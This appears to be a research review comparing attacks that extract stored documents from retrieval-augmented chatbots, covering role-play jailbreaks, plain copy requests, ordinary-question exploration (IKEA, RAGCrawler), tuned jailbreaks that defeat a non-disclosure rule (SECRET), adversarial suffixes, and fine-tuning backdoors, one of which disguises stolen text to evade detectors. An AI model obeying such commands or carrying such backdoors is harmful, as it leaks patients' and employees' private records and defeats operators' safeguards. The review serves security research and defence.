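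When the attacker didn't know the embedding algorithm, the amount of leaked text fell by between a third and three-quarters. Some of this drop came from the different model and command that Di Maio and colleagues used in that version. The share fetched depends less directly on the model, so it is a better measure of the effect of the missing knowledge. It fell by a quarter for the dialogues, almost half for the biomedical passages and 70% for Wikipedia.

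Qi and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested every pairing of three embedding algorithms. The attack did well when the attacker and the chatbot used the same algorithm, but fetched a much narrower variety of documents when they used different ones. Attacks that wrote their queries in natural language did about equally well in both cases. A suffix of meaningless tokens is adapted to the peculiarities of one algorithm, whereas ordinary sentences keep roughly the same meaning, and so the same neighbouring documents, under all of them.

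An attacker who lacks this knowledge can steer the queries another way. Di Maio and colleagues designed an attack that picks topics out of the documents already stolen, writes new queries about them, and gradually abandons topics that bring back duplicates. It extracted 56.2% of the patients' dialogues in 300 rounds and 95.8% in 4,305. Reaching the second figure took 14 times as many rounds, so here too the returns diminished quickly.

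### What the jailbreak contributed

Cohen and colleagues varied the target, the context size, the embedding algorithm and the model, but used the same role-play text as the command in every run. Their results therefore don't show what the attack would have recovered with a plain request for the documents.

The chatbot's template also contained no instruction to keep the fetched dialogues private, so there was no such rule for a jailbreak to overcome. It described the model as a medical question-and-answer bot and instructed it to answer the user's question using the dialogues. The models' own training might have led them to refuse a plain request for the dialogues, but the researchers didn't try one. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the command worked as a jailbreak, although it has the form of one.

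A plain request would probably have recovered a good deal, since it had already worked for Zeng and colleagues and for the Harvard-led team of Qi and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues cite the Zeng study as an example of entity extraction because of its queries for phone numbers, but they don't mention that Zeng and colleagues also extracted whole documents.

The three chatbots of Di Maio and colleagues offer the closest thing to a direct comparison. On patients' dialogues, the attack with random web text leaked about as much as the newer attack, which uses a role-play command and carefully constructed suffixes (37.8% against 37.6%). The newer attack did better on the other two databases, mostly because the system fetched a wider range of documents. Most fetched documents leaked under either attack, between 87% and 99% with the role-play command and between 79% and 100% with web text. The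 comparison is imperfect because the web-text attack could try up to four commands in turn until one worked, and it faced different and mostly smaller models. Still, the results give no sign that the role-play made the newer attack stronger.

Gemini 1.0 Pro returned an average of only 4.06 of the 20 documents, and the number varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.76. The model may have often refused, in which case a more effective jailbreak might have doubled the extraction rate. Or it may have been worse at following a long instruction or at reproducing so much text. The paper doesn't report how many replies were refusals and how many were partial copies, so the results fit both explanations.

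The wording of the command makes it harder to tell how much the role-play contributed. Besides assigning a role, the command tells the model to return all the documents in a set format and to disregard the suffix. These are ordinary, precise instructions, and similar ones also helped Liu and colleagues extract more from a graph-based system. The instructions in this command could have produced most of the effect without the role-play.

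This attack would be a good basis for testing whether the role-play helps extract documents. In most attacks, changing the command also changes which documents the system fetches, so either change could explain a difference in the results. Here, the attacker could search for a new suffix for each command to bring both versions close to the same targets. Researchers could then compare the role-play with a plain request, with and without an operator's instruction to keep the documents private.

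Cohen and colleagues list their attack's dependence on jailbreaking as a limitation, because developers keep patching models against known jailbreaks. The researchers also note that some jailbreaks shared online have lasted more than 240 days. But if the model would comply with a plain request, patching jailbreaks would not make the attack less effective.

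## Jailbreak, plain request or ordinary question: the commands compared

In their 2026 benchmark, Qi and colleagues compared four commands and kept the rest of the attack the same. A role-play jailbreak succeeded more often than a bare request to repeat the context, but less often than detailed copying instructions.

### Six attacks under the same conditions

Five of the six attacks in the benchmark combine anchor text with a command. In the main tests all five used the same command, so only the anchor text differed. Two were the adaptive and English-like methods of Cohen and colleagues. Another used random tokens as anchors, and a fourth used random sentences written by a language model. The fifth, CopyBreak, alternates between distant topics and the text around passages it has already stolen. The sixth attack, IKEA, has no command and asks only ordinary questions.

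The four main databases held HealthCareMagic dialogues, Enron emails, a *Harry Potter* collection and short encyclopedia entries about Pokémon. Qi and colleagues used three embedding models of different sizes and four language models: the open models Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Each attack used 200 queries with *k* = 3, for a total of 600 retrieval slots.

A single success figure can be low because the search kept fetching the same documents or because the model would not copy them. Qi and colleagues therefore scored the two steps separately and then together. For *N* queries,

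$$\text{fetching}=\frac{\text{different documents fetched}}{N\times k}\qquad \text{both}=\frac{\text{different documents fetched and repeated}}{N\times k}$$

The score for repeating measures how closely the replies match the fetched documents, once by wording and once by meaning. If 600 retrieval slots return 240 different dialogues, the fetching score is 40%. If the replies closely match 180 of those dialogues, the combined score is 30%. Both percentages are shares of the retrieval slots, not of the database.

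The table gives the results for patients' dialogues. The combined score counts a document as repeated if the reply is close enough to it in meaning.

| Attack | Fetching | Repeating (wording) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 4.0% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Random tokens | 14.7% | 99.6% | 14.7% |
| CopyBreak | 22.5% | 99.7% | 22.5% |
| English-like targets | 41.0% | 99.1% | 41.0% |
| Adaptive targets | 58.2% | 99.5% | 58.2% |
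| IKEA | 46.0% | 11.2% | 8.8% |

In all five attacks that included a command, the model copied nearly everything it received. The number of different dialogues extracted still ranged from 24 to 349, entirely because the anchor text differed. On these systems, which had no instruction to protect the documents, even a perfect command could have extracted little more.

### Four commands

Qi and colleagues then varied the command. The simplest one asked the model to repeat all the context. A second, taken from Zeng and colleagues, first told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. A third was a role-play, shortened from one used by Cohen and colleagues. The longest, from CopyBreak, gave step-by-step directions for copying the context exactly, with each sentence on its own line and no added remarks.

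The detailed directions had the highest success rate, followed by the role-play, the bare request and then the order to ignore earlier instructions, which often led to refusals. Qi and colleagues consider the bare request generally effective. The paper plots the rates as bars on a scale from 40% to 100% without printing the values, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps.

The success rate is also a poor measure of how much text leaked. A query succeeds if the system fetches at least one document from the target set and a language model classifies the reply as informative rather than a refusal, so a short summary of one record would count as much as a copy of three. IKEA had a success rate of 100% on the patients' dialogues, although the replies copied almost nothing. The comparison therefore mostly measures how well each command avoids refusals and empty answers.

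The four commands also overlapped. Each went into a template that told the model to disregard the anchor text and ended with another request for the context, so the order to ignore instructions also included a plain request. The detailed directions began by casting the model as someone who strictly follows the user's instructions, which is a mild form of role-play. They could have outperformed the jailbreak because of their precision, the role or both.

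The content of the database also mattered, as all four commands worked better on the *Harry Potter* and Pokémon collections than on patients' dialogues and company emails. Qi and colleagues suggest that private information makes a refusal more likely. If so, a jailbreak would help an attacker more with medical records than with a published novel.

The two commercial models copied more closely than the two open ones in every attack that used a command. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the commercial models being better at following instructions, which fits the earlier finding that instruction tuning greatly increased copying. On the short Pokémon entries, all the models copied almost word for word.

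### When the role-play drew more refusals

The jailbreak did worse in a test on another kind of system. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Graphs Don't Stay Secret*, built a graph of linked facts from 5,000 Enron emails and connected it to GPT-4o mini. They picked 50 entities, such as people, and sent ten queries about each entity with each of six published attack prompts. To compare the prompts themselves, they left out the specially constructed suffixes that some of the attacks use. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a word such as "sorry", "cannot" or "unable".

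They repeated the test after adding rules to the system prompt against disclosing the retrieved text or the structure of the graph.

| What the prompt asks for | Refused, original system prompt | Refused, with the added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stored text, first version | 0.2% | 29.9% |
| Stored text, second version | 99.6% | 100% |
| Entities and relationships, first version | 17.6% | 100% |
| Entities and relationships, second version | 8.4% | 100% |
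| All documents, in the role-play of Cohen and colleagues | 67.7% | 99.7% |
| A second jailbreak-style template | 100% | 100% |

The model refused the role-play far more often than one of the requests for stored text and less often than the other. Whether a prompt is a jailbreak is therefore a poor predictor of whether the model will refuse it. Song and colleagues conclude that the two jailbreak-style prompts gave no meaningful advantage.

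The last template in the table probably comes from the same work as the detailed directions that did best in the benchmark. If so, the same approach failed every time in another team's tests. This could be because the graph system's original prompt already asked the model to summarise its data, or because Song and colleagues did not use the benchmark's shared template. The model may also have reacted to wording that the benchmark's version left out.

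A low refusal rate did not guarantee a large leak. Prompts that asked for stored text recovered few of the graph's relationships, even under the original system prompt. Requests for entities and relationships recovered many more, until the added rules stopped them.

Jailbreaking does not appear to cause the escalation from single items to whole documents, since neither study found a system that gave single items to a plain request but whole documents only to a jailbreak. In the benchmark, a plain request was enough to extract documents, and the role-play succeeded somewhat more often. In the graph system, the role-play did worse than the most successful plain request. A jailbreak can still matter where the model refuses everything simpler, but in these results it is one of several ways to get a model to comply.

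### An attacker with the wrong embedding model

Qi and colleagues measured how much less effective the adaptive method is on the Enron emails when the attacker's embedding model differs from the target system's. The table shows fetching scores averaged over three matching pairs of embedding models and over six mismatched pairs.

| Attack | Same embedding model | Different embedding models | Range when different |
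|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive targets | 74.0% | 36.2% | 25.5–43.5% |
| IKEA | 34.8% | 33.4% | 23.7–45.5% |
| CopyBreak | 25.2% | 31.4% | 22.0–43.0% |

With mismatched embedding models, the adaptive method lost about half of its variety and most of its lead. IKEA lost almost nothing. CopyBreak scored higher for no obvious reason, and the difference may be chance.

### Whole records, fixed chunks or linked facts

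How the operator stores the documents also affects what an attacker can fetch. Qi and colleagues stored the medical and Enron collections in three ways: as whole records, as fixed-length chunks that overlapped by 20%, and as triplets. A triplet is a fact made of two things and the relation between them, such as "Anna Berg – phone number – 555-0142".

Qi and colleagues counted the pieces of key private information the system fetched and divided by the number of tokens it fetched. Comparing counts of documents would be unfair, because one record may become a dozen triplets. Fixed chunks scored lowest in all three attacks they tested, and triplets scored highest. A chunk may end in the middle of a record, and neighbouring chunks overlap, so they repeat some text. Triplets leave out most of the words that carry no private information.

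Triplets can score high per token and still leak less per query, because three triplets can hold only a few private details, while three whole records might contain 15. The score also measures only what the search retrieves, before the model has repeated or refused anything.

### Queries that differ from one another

Requiring each query to differ from earlier ones gave the adaptive method about 38 more documents per 600 slots. IKEA gained more, with its average fetching score across the four databases rising from 24.5% to 35.5%. Qi and colleagues found almost no gain for random sentences (11.7% to 12.4%) or CopyBreak (26.5% to 27.7%). CopyBreak deliberately returns to the text around stolen passages, so varying the queries may not prevent much of its overlap.

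In attacks that already made the model copy nearly everything, this change to the anchor text extracted additional documents that no jailbreak could have extracted.

### How IKEA explores a database with ordinary questions

An attacker can also collect a database's contents without asking the model to copy them. In *Silent Leaks*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) designed IKEA (Implicit Knowledge Extraction Attack) to do this through questions that a normal user might ask. In *Connect the Dots*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such attacks "implicit" and use "explicit" for attacks that tell the model to reproduce text.

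The attacker needs to know only the general subject of the database. A language model generates a varied list of terms related to that subject, and the attacker asks an ordinary question about one of them. If the reply is irrelevant or "I don't know", the attacker becomes less likely to choose similar terms. After a useful reply, the attacker picks a term close to the reply but as far as possible from the question just asked. At the clinic, a question about a racing heart might bring up hay fever tablets, and the next question might be about rashes caused by allergy medicines. When the replies start to repeat, the attacker returns to the original list.

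An attacker who doesn't know the database's subject can infer it by asking general questions and comparing the system's replies with those of a model that has no database. In tests by Wang and colleagues, IKEA's fetching score on patients' dialogues fell only from 88% to 83% when the attack started from an inferred subject.

The main experiments used 256 questions. For each one, the system retrieved 16 documents and kept the best four, giving 1,024 slots in total. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B without defences. The number of documents is the fetching score multiplied by the number of slots.

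| Database | Size | Fetched by IKEA | Share of database | Fetched by the attack of Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' dialogues | 112,000 | 891 (87% of slots) | 0.8% | 420 |
| *Harry Potter* | 26,000 | 686 (67%) | 2.6% | 276 |
| Pokémon | 1,270 | 625 (61%) | 49% | 297 |
| Legal contracts | 14,000 | 594 (58%) | 4.2% | 72 |
| General questions | 5.33 million | 666 (65%) | 0.01% | 102 |

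Wang and colleagues write that IKEA extracts over 91% of the text chunks. That figure is the share of retrieval slots filled with new documents in one of their set-ups, and it amounts to about 930 of the 112,000 dialogues. It also includes every document retrieved for a reply that was not a refusal, even if the reply used nothing from it.

In its designers' tests, IKEA fetched more than twice as many documents as the attack of Cohen and colleagues in all five databases. In the benchmark, that attack fetched more than IKEA from the patients' dialogues (58.2% of slots against 46.0%) and from the Enron emails (90.5% against 20.8%). Wang and colleagues got nearly the same scores without the extra sorting step, so that step does not explain the disagreement. Tuning may be part of the reason, since IKEA's designers knew how to set it up well. They also report that when the chatbot used a different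 embedding model, the other attack's score on patients' dialogues fell from 41% to 15%, while IKEA's rose from 87% to 91%.

The two attacks took similar amounts of time. On a server with eight high-end graphics processors, 256 queries took 87 minutes with IKEA and 111 minutes with the attack of Cohen and colleagues. The latter averaged about 26 seconds per query, whereas Di Maio and colleagues reported 16 to 19 minutes, so the time needed to construct suffixes depends heavily on the attacker's equipment.

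### Asking directly, in a role or naturally

Wang and colleagues also compared three wordings within IKEA, using the model DeepSeek-V3 and 128 queries. The direct version asked for all detailed information about a term. The version they call a jailbreak first gave the model a suitable role, such as a doctor or a *Harry Potter* fan, and then made the same request. The third was IKEA's usual natural question. Each cell gives the share of queries the system answered, followed by the fetching score.

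| Database | Direct | With a role | Natural question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' dialogues | 53% / 52% | 57% / 57% | 99% / 93% |
| *Harry Potter* | 16% / 15% | 52% / 50% | 94% / 92% |
| Pokémon | 20% / 19% | 44% / 43% | 83% / 75% |

The role made little difference on medical questions, but it tripled the number of answers about *Harry Potter* and doubled the number about Pokémon. This is the clearest benefit from a role in any of these comparisons, but natural questions still did better in every case. The fetching score stays within eight percentage points of the share of queries answered in every cell, so the wording affected whether the attacker got an answer much more than which documents the system fetched.

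The result has limited bearing on document extraction, because none of the three versions asked for a copy of the stored text. Telling a model to answer as a doctor is also much milder than the role-play Cohen and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues do not state whether filters against malicious queries were on during this test. If the filters were on, they, rather than the model, may account for the low rates for direct requests.

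### Knowledge without copies

In the benchmark, IKEA fetched 276 different dialogues from the medical database, but its replies conveyed the meaning of only 53 closely enough to count. The adaptive method fetched 349, and its replies met that standard for all of them. For similarity in wording, IKEA's replies scored about 11% on average on both the medical database and Enron. Qi and colleagues describe this as a substantial reduction in sensitive leakage.

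Some of that 11% is probably not leakage, since any two texts about the same illness share some words. Wang and colleagues tested this by sending the same 256 questions to a model with and without the database. On medical questions, the average ROUGE-L overlap with the closest stored document was 0.11 without the database and 0.28 with it, while similarity in meaning rose from 0.58 to 0.71. The other two collections showed the same pattern. So the replies contained material from the database, but much of their resemblance to the stored documents came from the subject and from what the model already knew.

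To rule out memorised text, Wang and colleagues also filled a database with BBC news articles from June 2025, long after the target model's training data ended. The replies had an average overlap of 0.35 with the closest article, higher than on the medical data. They did not report the overlap for the same questions without the articles, although the model was very unlikely to know about the events.

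Yao and colleagues' attack, RAGCrawler, improves on IKEA's exploration by keeping a map of everything the replies have revealed and looking for gaps in it. If a support database has so far described a repair for two of three known faults, the next question is about the third. With 1,000 queries, RAGCrawler covered 66.8% of the documents on average across four collections and four models, and 84.4% in the best case. Like IKEA's score, this coverage counts the documents the system fetched, not how much of their content reached the attacker.

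They also give a theoretical benchmark for such attacks. Suppose that an attacker always asks the question with the largest expected number of new documents, given everything learned so far. With *B* queries, the expected coverage then satisfies

$$E[\text{coverage}_{\text{greedy}}]\ \ge\ \Big(1-\frac{1}{e}\Big)\,E[\text{coverage}_{\text{best}}]\ \approx\ 0.63\,E[\text{coverage}_{\text{best}}]$$

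where the best attacker plans all *B* queries perfectly. Looking one question ahead therefore costs at most 37% of the coverage that perfect planning would achieve. A real attacker cannot see how many new documents a question will fetch, so RAGCrawler estimates the gain from how fast its map is growing. The guarantee does not carry over to an estimate.

### Which harm follows from which leak

Privacy depends more on which details leak than on how much text does. A verbatim copy of Anna Berg's record reveals her name, phone number and complaint. An ordinary answer might mention only that some patients notice a racing heart after starting hay fever tablets, which reveals nothing about her. But if the attacker already knows her name and asks about her, a paraphrase can reveal her complaint as well as a copy can. Wang and colleagues measured overlap, similarity and usefulness, not leaked names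 or phone numbers, so their results do not show how much private information IKEA obtains.

Copyright protects the way a work is written much more than the facts in it, so copying out a textbook or a novel is a clearer infringement than collecting explanations of its contents. Wang and colleagues present IKEA as a copyright risk, but that risk is smaller when the replies are paraphrases. Other protections may still apply, and Yao and colleagues mention licence terms and trade secrets.

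A rival service needs the knowledge but not the original wording. Such knowledge can be expensive to assemble. Wang and colleagues cite costs of about $120 million for Cyc, $10 million for YAGO and $5.1 million for DBpedia, three large collections of structured facts.

They built substitute services from what IKEA had collected and tested two of them. The medical one, which had to name a patient's condition from a description of symptoms, gave exactly the right name in 38% of cases, compared with 41% for a system using the original database. On Pokémon, a subject on which language models have little prior knowledge, a substitute built from 512 queries answered 43% of multiple-choice questions correctly. A system using the original database scored 94% in a separate test of the same kind. Yao and colleagues report that the answers from RAGCrawler's best substitute had a similarity of 0.699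 to those of the system it imitated. A service of that quality would not replace the original for a demanding customer, but building it would cost little more than the queries.

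## When the model refuses: tuned jailbreaks and planted backdoors

In most of the experiments so far, the model had no instruction to keep the stored documents private, so a jailbreak had little to overcome. A study by He and colleagues attacked four models with an ordinary system prompt, and again with an added rule that prohibited direct disclosure from the database and told the model to reject requests to repeat its input. With the rule in place, plain requests extracted almost nothing from three of the four models, but a jailbreak tuned for the purpose extracted between a third and a half of a medical database from all four.

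### The parts of a SECRET query

He and colleagues call their attack SECRET and write each of its queries as

$$\hat p_i=\mathcal J(p_e)\oplus t_i$$

Here *p<sub>e</sub>* is the bare request for a copy, and *t<sub>i</sub>* is the anchor text of query *i*. The jailbreak operator 𝒥 rewords the request so that the model will not refuse it. A system's reasons for refusing usually stay the same from one query to the next, so an attacker can fix the command 𝒥(*p<sub>e</sub>*) in advance and change only the anchor. Older attacks fit the same formula. In the attack by Zeng and colleagues, 𝒥 leaves the request as it is, and in the one by Cohen and colleagues, 𝒥 adds a fixed role-play.

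SECRET requests every document word for word, with a number in front of each. To tune the jailbreak, one language model proposes new wordings and another scores the target's replies, over several rounds. Tuning took fewer than 16 queries to the target on average. Wording tuned on one model often worked on others. With a command tuned on Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini refused 5.7% of queries and DeepSeek-V3 refused none.

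The first anchor is a random passage of ordinary text. When it brings back a new document, the attacker writes further anchors on related subjects, and returns to random text once these stop bringing back new documents. At the clinic, finding one allergy record would lead to queries about other allergies. Cohen and colleagues instead steered their queries away from everything they had already extracted. In the view of He and colleagues, this tends to push queries into parts of the embedding space far from any real document.

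He and colleagues compare random anchors with related ones in an idealised model, where *n* is the number of stored documents and *c* the number of new ones that each query on a related subject finds. After *Q* queries, the attacker has

$$D_{\text{random}}=n\left(1-e^{-kQ/n}\right)\qquad D_{\text{related}}=cQ$$

With *n* = 1,000, *k* = 10 and *c* = 5, random anchors work better until about query 160. After that, they retrieve so many repeats that exploring related subjects works better.

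### With and without a rule against copying

In the main comparison, the systems retrieved ten documents per query. The published percentages are consistent with a database of 1,000 HealthCareMagic dialogues and 300 queries, enough to retrieve each document three times. The table covers SECRET, the attacks already described, and RAG-Thief, which combines a plain request with anchors that continue the text of stolen documents. Each cell gives the share of the database extracted without the rule, followed by the share extracted with it.

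| Attack | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request (Harvard-led team) | 11.1% / 0% | 5.5% / 0% | 18.2% / 0% | 19.3% / 17.8% |
| Plain request (Zeng and colleagues) | 7.6% / 0% | 23.5% / 1.0% | 23.1% / 0% | 23.6% / 8.0% |
| Plain request (RAG-Thief) | 0% / 0% | 25.0% / 0% | 39.2% / 0% | 44.7% / 0% |
| Role-play (Cohen and colleagues) | 0% / 0% | 15.2% / 16.4% | 14.7% / 0% | 16.1% / 8.2% |
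| Tuned jailbreak (SECRET) | 36.5% / 34.0% | 49.1% / 48.1% | 48.3% / 45.7% | 48.7% / 49.4% |

The abstract by He and colleagues highlights that SECRET extracted 35% of the data from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while every other attack extracted 0%. That contrast holds only under the rule. Without it, two of the plain requests extracted 11.1% and 7.6% of the medical dialogues. On a database of Enron emails, the same two extracted 13.0% and 24.5%, the latter by asking the model to repeat the context. SECRET, the most elaborate attack, extracted 32.6% of the emails, only a third more than that request.

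He and colleagues write that Claude refused nearly all of the earlier attacks even without the rule, but their table for that test shows refusal rates between 0% and 45%. The rates near 100% come from the test with the rule.

Without the rule, Claude refused only 9% of the medical queries that used the role-play and none of RAG-Thief's, yet neither attack extracted any documents. The paper doesn't explain what Claude wrote instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and extracting documents from later models is not necessarily harder, since Zhang and colleagues found that models better at following instructions tend to leak more.

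The rule reduced the share of the medical dialogues that SECRET extracted by at most 2.6 percentage points. The search limited the attack. SECRET missed at least half of the dialogues on every model, even though no model refused more than 7.7% of its queries and 300 queries that fetched documents uniformly at random would have covered about 95% of the database.

### How much the tuning contributed

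He and colleagues also tested SECRET by adding one part at a time, using GPT-4o mini and the medical dialogues. With random anchors, the model refused every query that simply requested a copy, but only 7% of queries that used the tuned command, which extracted 32.5% of the database. Choosing anchors with the full method raised extraction to 54.2%. The rule was presumably in force throughout, since GPT-4o mini refused at most 3% of plain requests without it.

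This is the best evidence in any of these studies that a jailbreak can turn no leak into a large one. But the tuned command was probably also a more precise request for the copy than the simple one, so clearer instructions may explain some of the gain. The figures also vary between tests, as the main results give 45.7% for the full attack on the same model and data.

Without the rule, RAG-Thief's plain request and well-chosen anchors came fairly close to SECRET on two models, scoring 39.2% against SECRET's 48.3% on GPT-4o mini and 44.7% against 48.7% on DeepSeek-V3. Under the rule, both models refused all its queries, so the anchors did not help.

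### Jailbreaks that stop working with retrieval

He and colleagues tried two existing general-purpose jailbreaks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and neither extracted a document. Claude refused 92% of the queries from the first, which uses persuasion, and 96% from the second, which evolves new variants of known templates. Such jailbreaks are designed to get any harmful answer, whereas theft requires an exact copy of a long text. He and colleagues suspect that an elaborate story distracts the model from the simple task of copying, and that companies have trained their models to recognise such stories.

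Retrieval causes another difficulty. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) examined it in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, using two methods that tune a suffix for a harmful question. They tested Llama-3-8B and a version of Mistral-7B, with a keyword search over about 20 million Wikipedia passages. For each model, they picked 50 questions that it refused to answer both with and without documents.

When they tuned the suffixes on Llama-3-8B without any documents, the suffixes usually worked as long as the model had none. Most failed once the system added documents to the prompt, regardless of how many. An and colleagues then tuned new suffixes with documents in the prompt, using the five that the original question had fetched. These suffixes worked well with those five documents, but less well in a live system, because adding a suffix changes the query and therefore the search results. If *q* is the question,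 *s* the suffix and *D<sub>k</sub>* the set of fetched documents, then

$$\text{tuned with }D_k(q),\qquad\text{used with }D_k(q\oplus s)$$

The suffixes tuned with documents still did better than those tuned without. On Mistral, a less cautious model, more of the attacks carried over, but a gap remained.

An and colleagues counted harmful answers, such as advice on committing a crime, and did not try to steal documents. A thief should find it at least as difficult, because the command has to work whatever the search returns. SECRET tunes its commands on a working retrieval system, which may be why they kept working across hundreds of different prompts.

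Adding documents can make a model less safe. When An and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B more than 5,000 harmful questions directly, the share it answered unsafely rose from 0.3% without documents to 9.2% with them, although most of the documents were harmless. They suggest that safety training doesn't carry over well to summarising documents. A borrowed jailbreak can therefore fail on a system that is less safe overall than the model alone.

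### A string tuned for copying

*MARAGE* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that adds a string of about 20 tokens to the user's question. The researchers adjusted the string on 50 example texts, using the internal workings of open models to find which changes made a model more likely to copy a text exactly. They gave extra weight to the first words of each text, because a model that has begun to copy a text tends to continue.

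Hu and colleagues tested five open models with six to eight billion parameters and counted a success only if the reply contained the whole text word for word. On long web passages, the hardest of four collections, the handwritten request from Zeng and colleagues succeeded between 8% and 60% of the time, depending on the model, and the tuned string between 47% and 89%. The largest increase was on Llama-3-8B, from 8% to 80%. When Hu and colleagues told that model not to repeat its context, the handwritten request's success rate fell to about 1%, while the string's stayed at 79%.

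Strings tuned on three of the models also worked on others, extracting between 63% and 100% of short biomedical texts, although a text counted as extracted if any of the three versions of the string succeeded.

The string did more than overcome refusals. Two of the five models, GPT-J and OPT, had no training in following instructions, and the string made them copy more too. The handwritten request also seems to have had less influence on Llama-3-8B as the reply went on. Hu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect from the model's internal activity whether the prompt contained an attack. On a scale where 1 is perfect information, the handwritten request scored 0.46 at the fifth token of the reply and 0.03 at the hundredth, while the string stayed at 0.98. The researchers think the original question gradually outweighs the handwritten request, so the model shifts from copying towards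 answering.

Hu and colleagues used ready-made pairs of questions and documents instead of running a search, so their results don't show how the string would affect which documents a working system retrieves. The findings of An and colleagues suggest that it could change the selection.

### Training the model to leak

An attacker who can influence a model's training can make it leak documents later without a jailbreak. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. They planted it during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a subject such as medicine. In 5% of the training examples, the question contained a trigger word and the target answer was a copy of the documents in the prompt. After training, the model answered ordinary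 questions normally but copied the fetched documents when a question contained the trigger.

Peng and colleagues tested three open models on four sets of medical questions. The systems fetched three documents per query, and an attack counted as a success if it extracted at least one of them. The table gives average success rates and includes, for comparison, the Harvard-led team's attack, which asks the model to copy the preceding text.

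| Model | Plain request, before fine-tuning | Plain request, after fine-tuning | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 36% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 59% | 97% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 94% |

The backdoor made by far the largest difference on Gemma-2B, which hardly ever copied anything on request. Peng and colleagues attribute its failure to copy to the small model's weakness at following instructions. If they are right, a better jailbreak would not have helped much, because the model wasn't refusing requests it could otherwise have followed.

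On the other two models, plain requests already worked on more than half of the questions before fine-tuning. Training on medical questions made these requests less effective, presumably because it strengthened the models' tendency to answer. In one test, on biomedical research questions with Llama, the backdoor succeeded only 31% of the time, while the plain request from Zeng and colleagues reached 44%.

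Cutting the share of poisoned data from 5% to 3% lowered the success rate of Llama's backdoor only slightly, from 98.4% to 97.6% on one set of questions, and the model's accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. Instructing Gemma not to repeat the context lowered its backdoor's success rate only from 97.0% to 94.6%. The backdoor also made Gemma easier to attack without the trigger. On one set of questions, three plain requests that had succeeded at most 1% of the time succeeded 16% to 19% of the time after the backdoor was planted.

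To plant such a backdoor, an attacker must get examples into someone's fine-tuning data. The supplier of a public medical dataset, or anyone able to contribute to one, could do this. The clinic might then download a medical model that another company had trained on the data, or use the data to train its own. The backdoor still worked about 91% of the time in the second case, where the operator also included its own documents in the training. The attacker must also be able to send questions to the finished chatbot, and copying a large database takes a great many questions.

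*RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more powerful attacker who controls the training itself, such as a developer who publishes models or a firm that fine-tunes them for customers. The attacker's backdoor makes the model disguise stolen text in a form the attacker can decode. With 40% of the training data poisoned, it succeeded in 58% to 100% of attempts on three models of about three billion parameters. Three detectors lowered the success rate by at most 10 percentage points, compared with up to 100 points for a backdoor that copies text openly. The backdoor also persisted after further training on clean data.

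Some of these successes would have occurred without a backdoor. The unmodified models' ordinary answers passed the same test of similarity to the retrieved documents 40% to 44% of the time on a collection of code, but almost never on medical dialogues and emails.

### Which step the jailbreak makes possible

A jailbreak can help only where the model would otherwise withhold a document. Without the rule, GPT-4o mini refused between 0% and 3% of the plain requests, so removing every refusal could have added very little. With the rule, it refused almost all of them, and a command that it would obey could extract close to half of the database. This is consistent with the 2026 benchmark by Qi and colleagues, which had no such rule and in which role-play was only somewhat more successful than a bare request.

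He and colleagues recommend focusing on the results with the rule, because they expect operators to add one as soon as they hear of these attacks. An attacker may still do well without tuning the command. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed command and adapted only the anchor text. The attack recovered up to 96.9% of a database within a set number of queries. In the best case, it copied half of a database with about a seventh of the queries that existing attacks needed.

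He and colleagues never asked the protected models for single items, such as a phone number or a diagnosis, so they did not test the escalation from single items to whole documents. Their jailbreak raised the number of documents extracted from none to hundreds, but the results do not show whether a plain request would have obtained single items. A rule against disclosing anything from the database might well block both items and documents, in which case the jailbreak would unlock them together.

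The strongest evidence for the role-play of Cohen and colleagues comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Under the rule, the role-play extracted 16.4% of the medical dialogues and 20.7% of the Enron emails, about as much as without the rule. The rule reduced the yield of Zeng and colleagues' request from 23.5% to 1.0% on the dialogues and from 27.0% to zero on the emails. But the role-play extracted nothing from GPT-4o mini under the rule, and on DeepSeek-V3 it extracted only about half as much as the Harvard-led team's plain request.

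## Six attacks on fourteen newer models

The papers described so far used different models, databases and numbers of queries, so their results are hard to compare. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues published LeakDojo, a framework for running such attacks under the same conditions. They tested six attacks on fourteen models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Their main finding is that leakage is close to the product of the share of queries that make the model copy something and the variety of documents that the queries fetch.

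### The attacks and the databases

Each attack sent 200 queries, and the system retrieved five documents for each query, so each attack had 1,000 retrieval slots. The databases held 577,401 Enron emails, 57,638 financial texts, 5,183 scientific texts and 3,633 medical texts, each stored whole. The researchers attacked six of the models on all four databases and the other eight only on the medical one. Their main results are averages over three versions of the system: a basic version, one with a reranker, and one with both a reranker and a query rewriter.

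Four of the attacks are familiar: the random web text of Zeng and colleagues, the copying request of the Harvard-led team, the role-play attack of Cohen and colleagues, and IKEA. The copying request used new anchor texts written by a language model. IKEA normally asks ordinary questions without any command, but LeakDojo added one telling the model to ignore earlier questions and return stored text. IKEA's results in LeakDojo therefore don't show how well ordinary questions work on their own.

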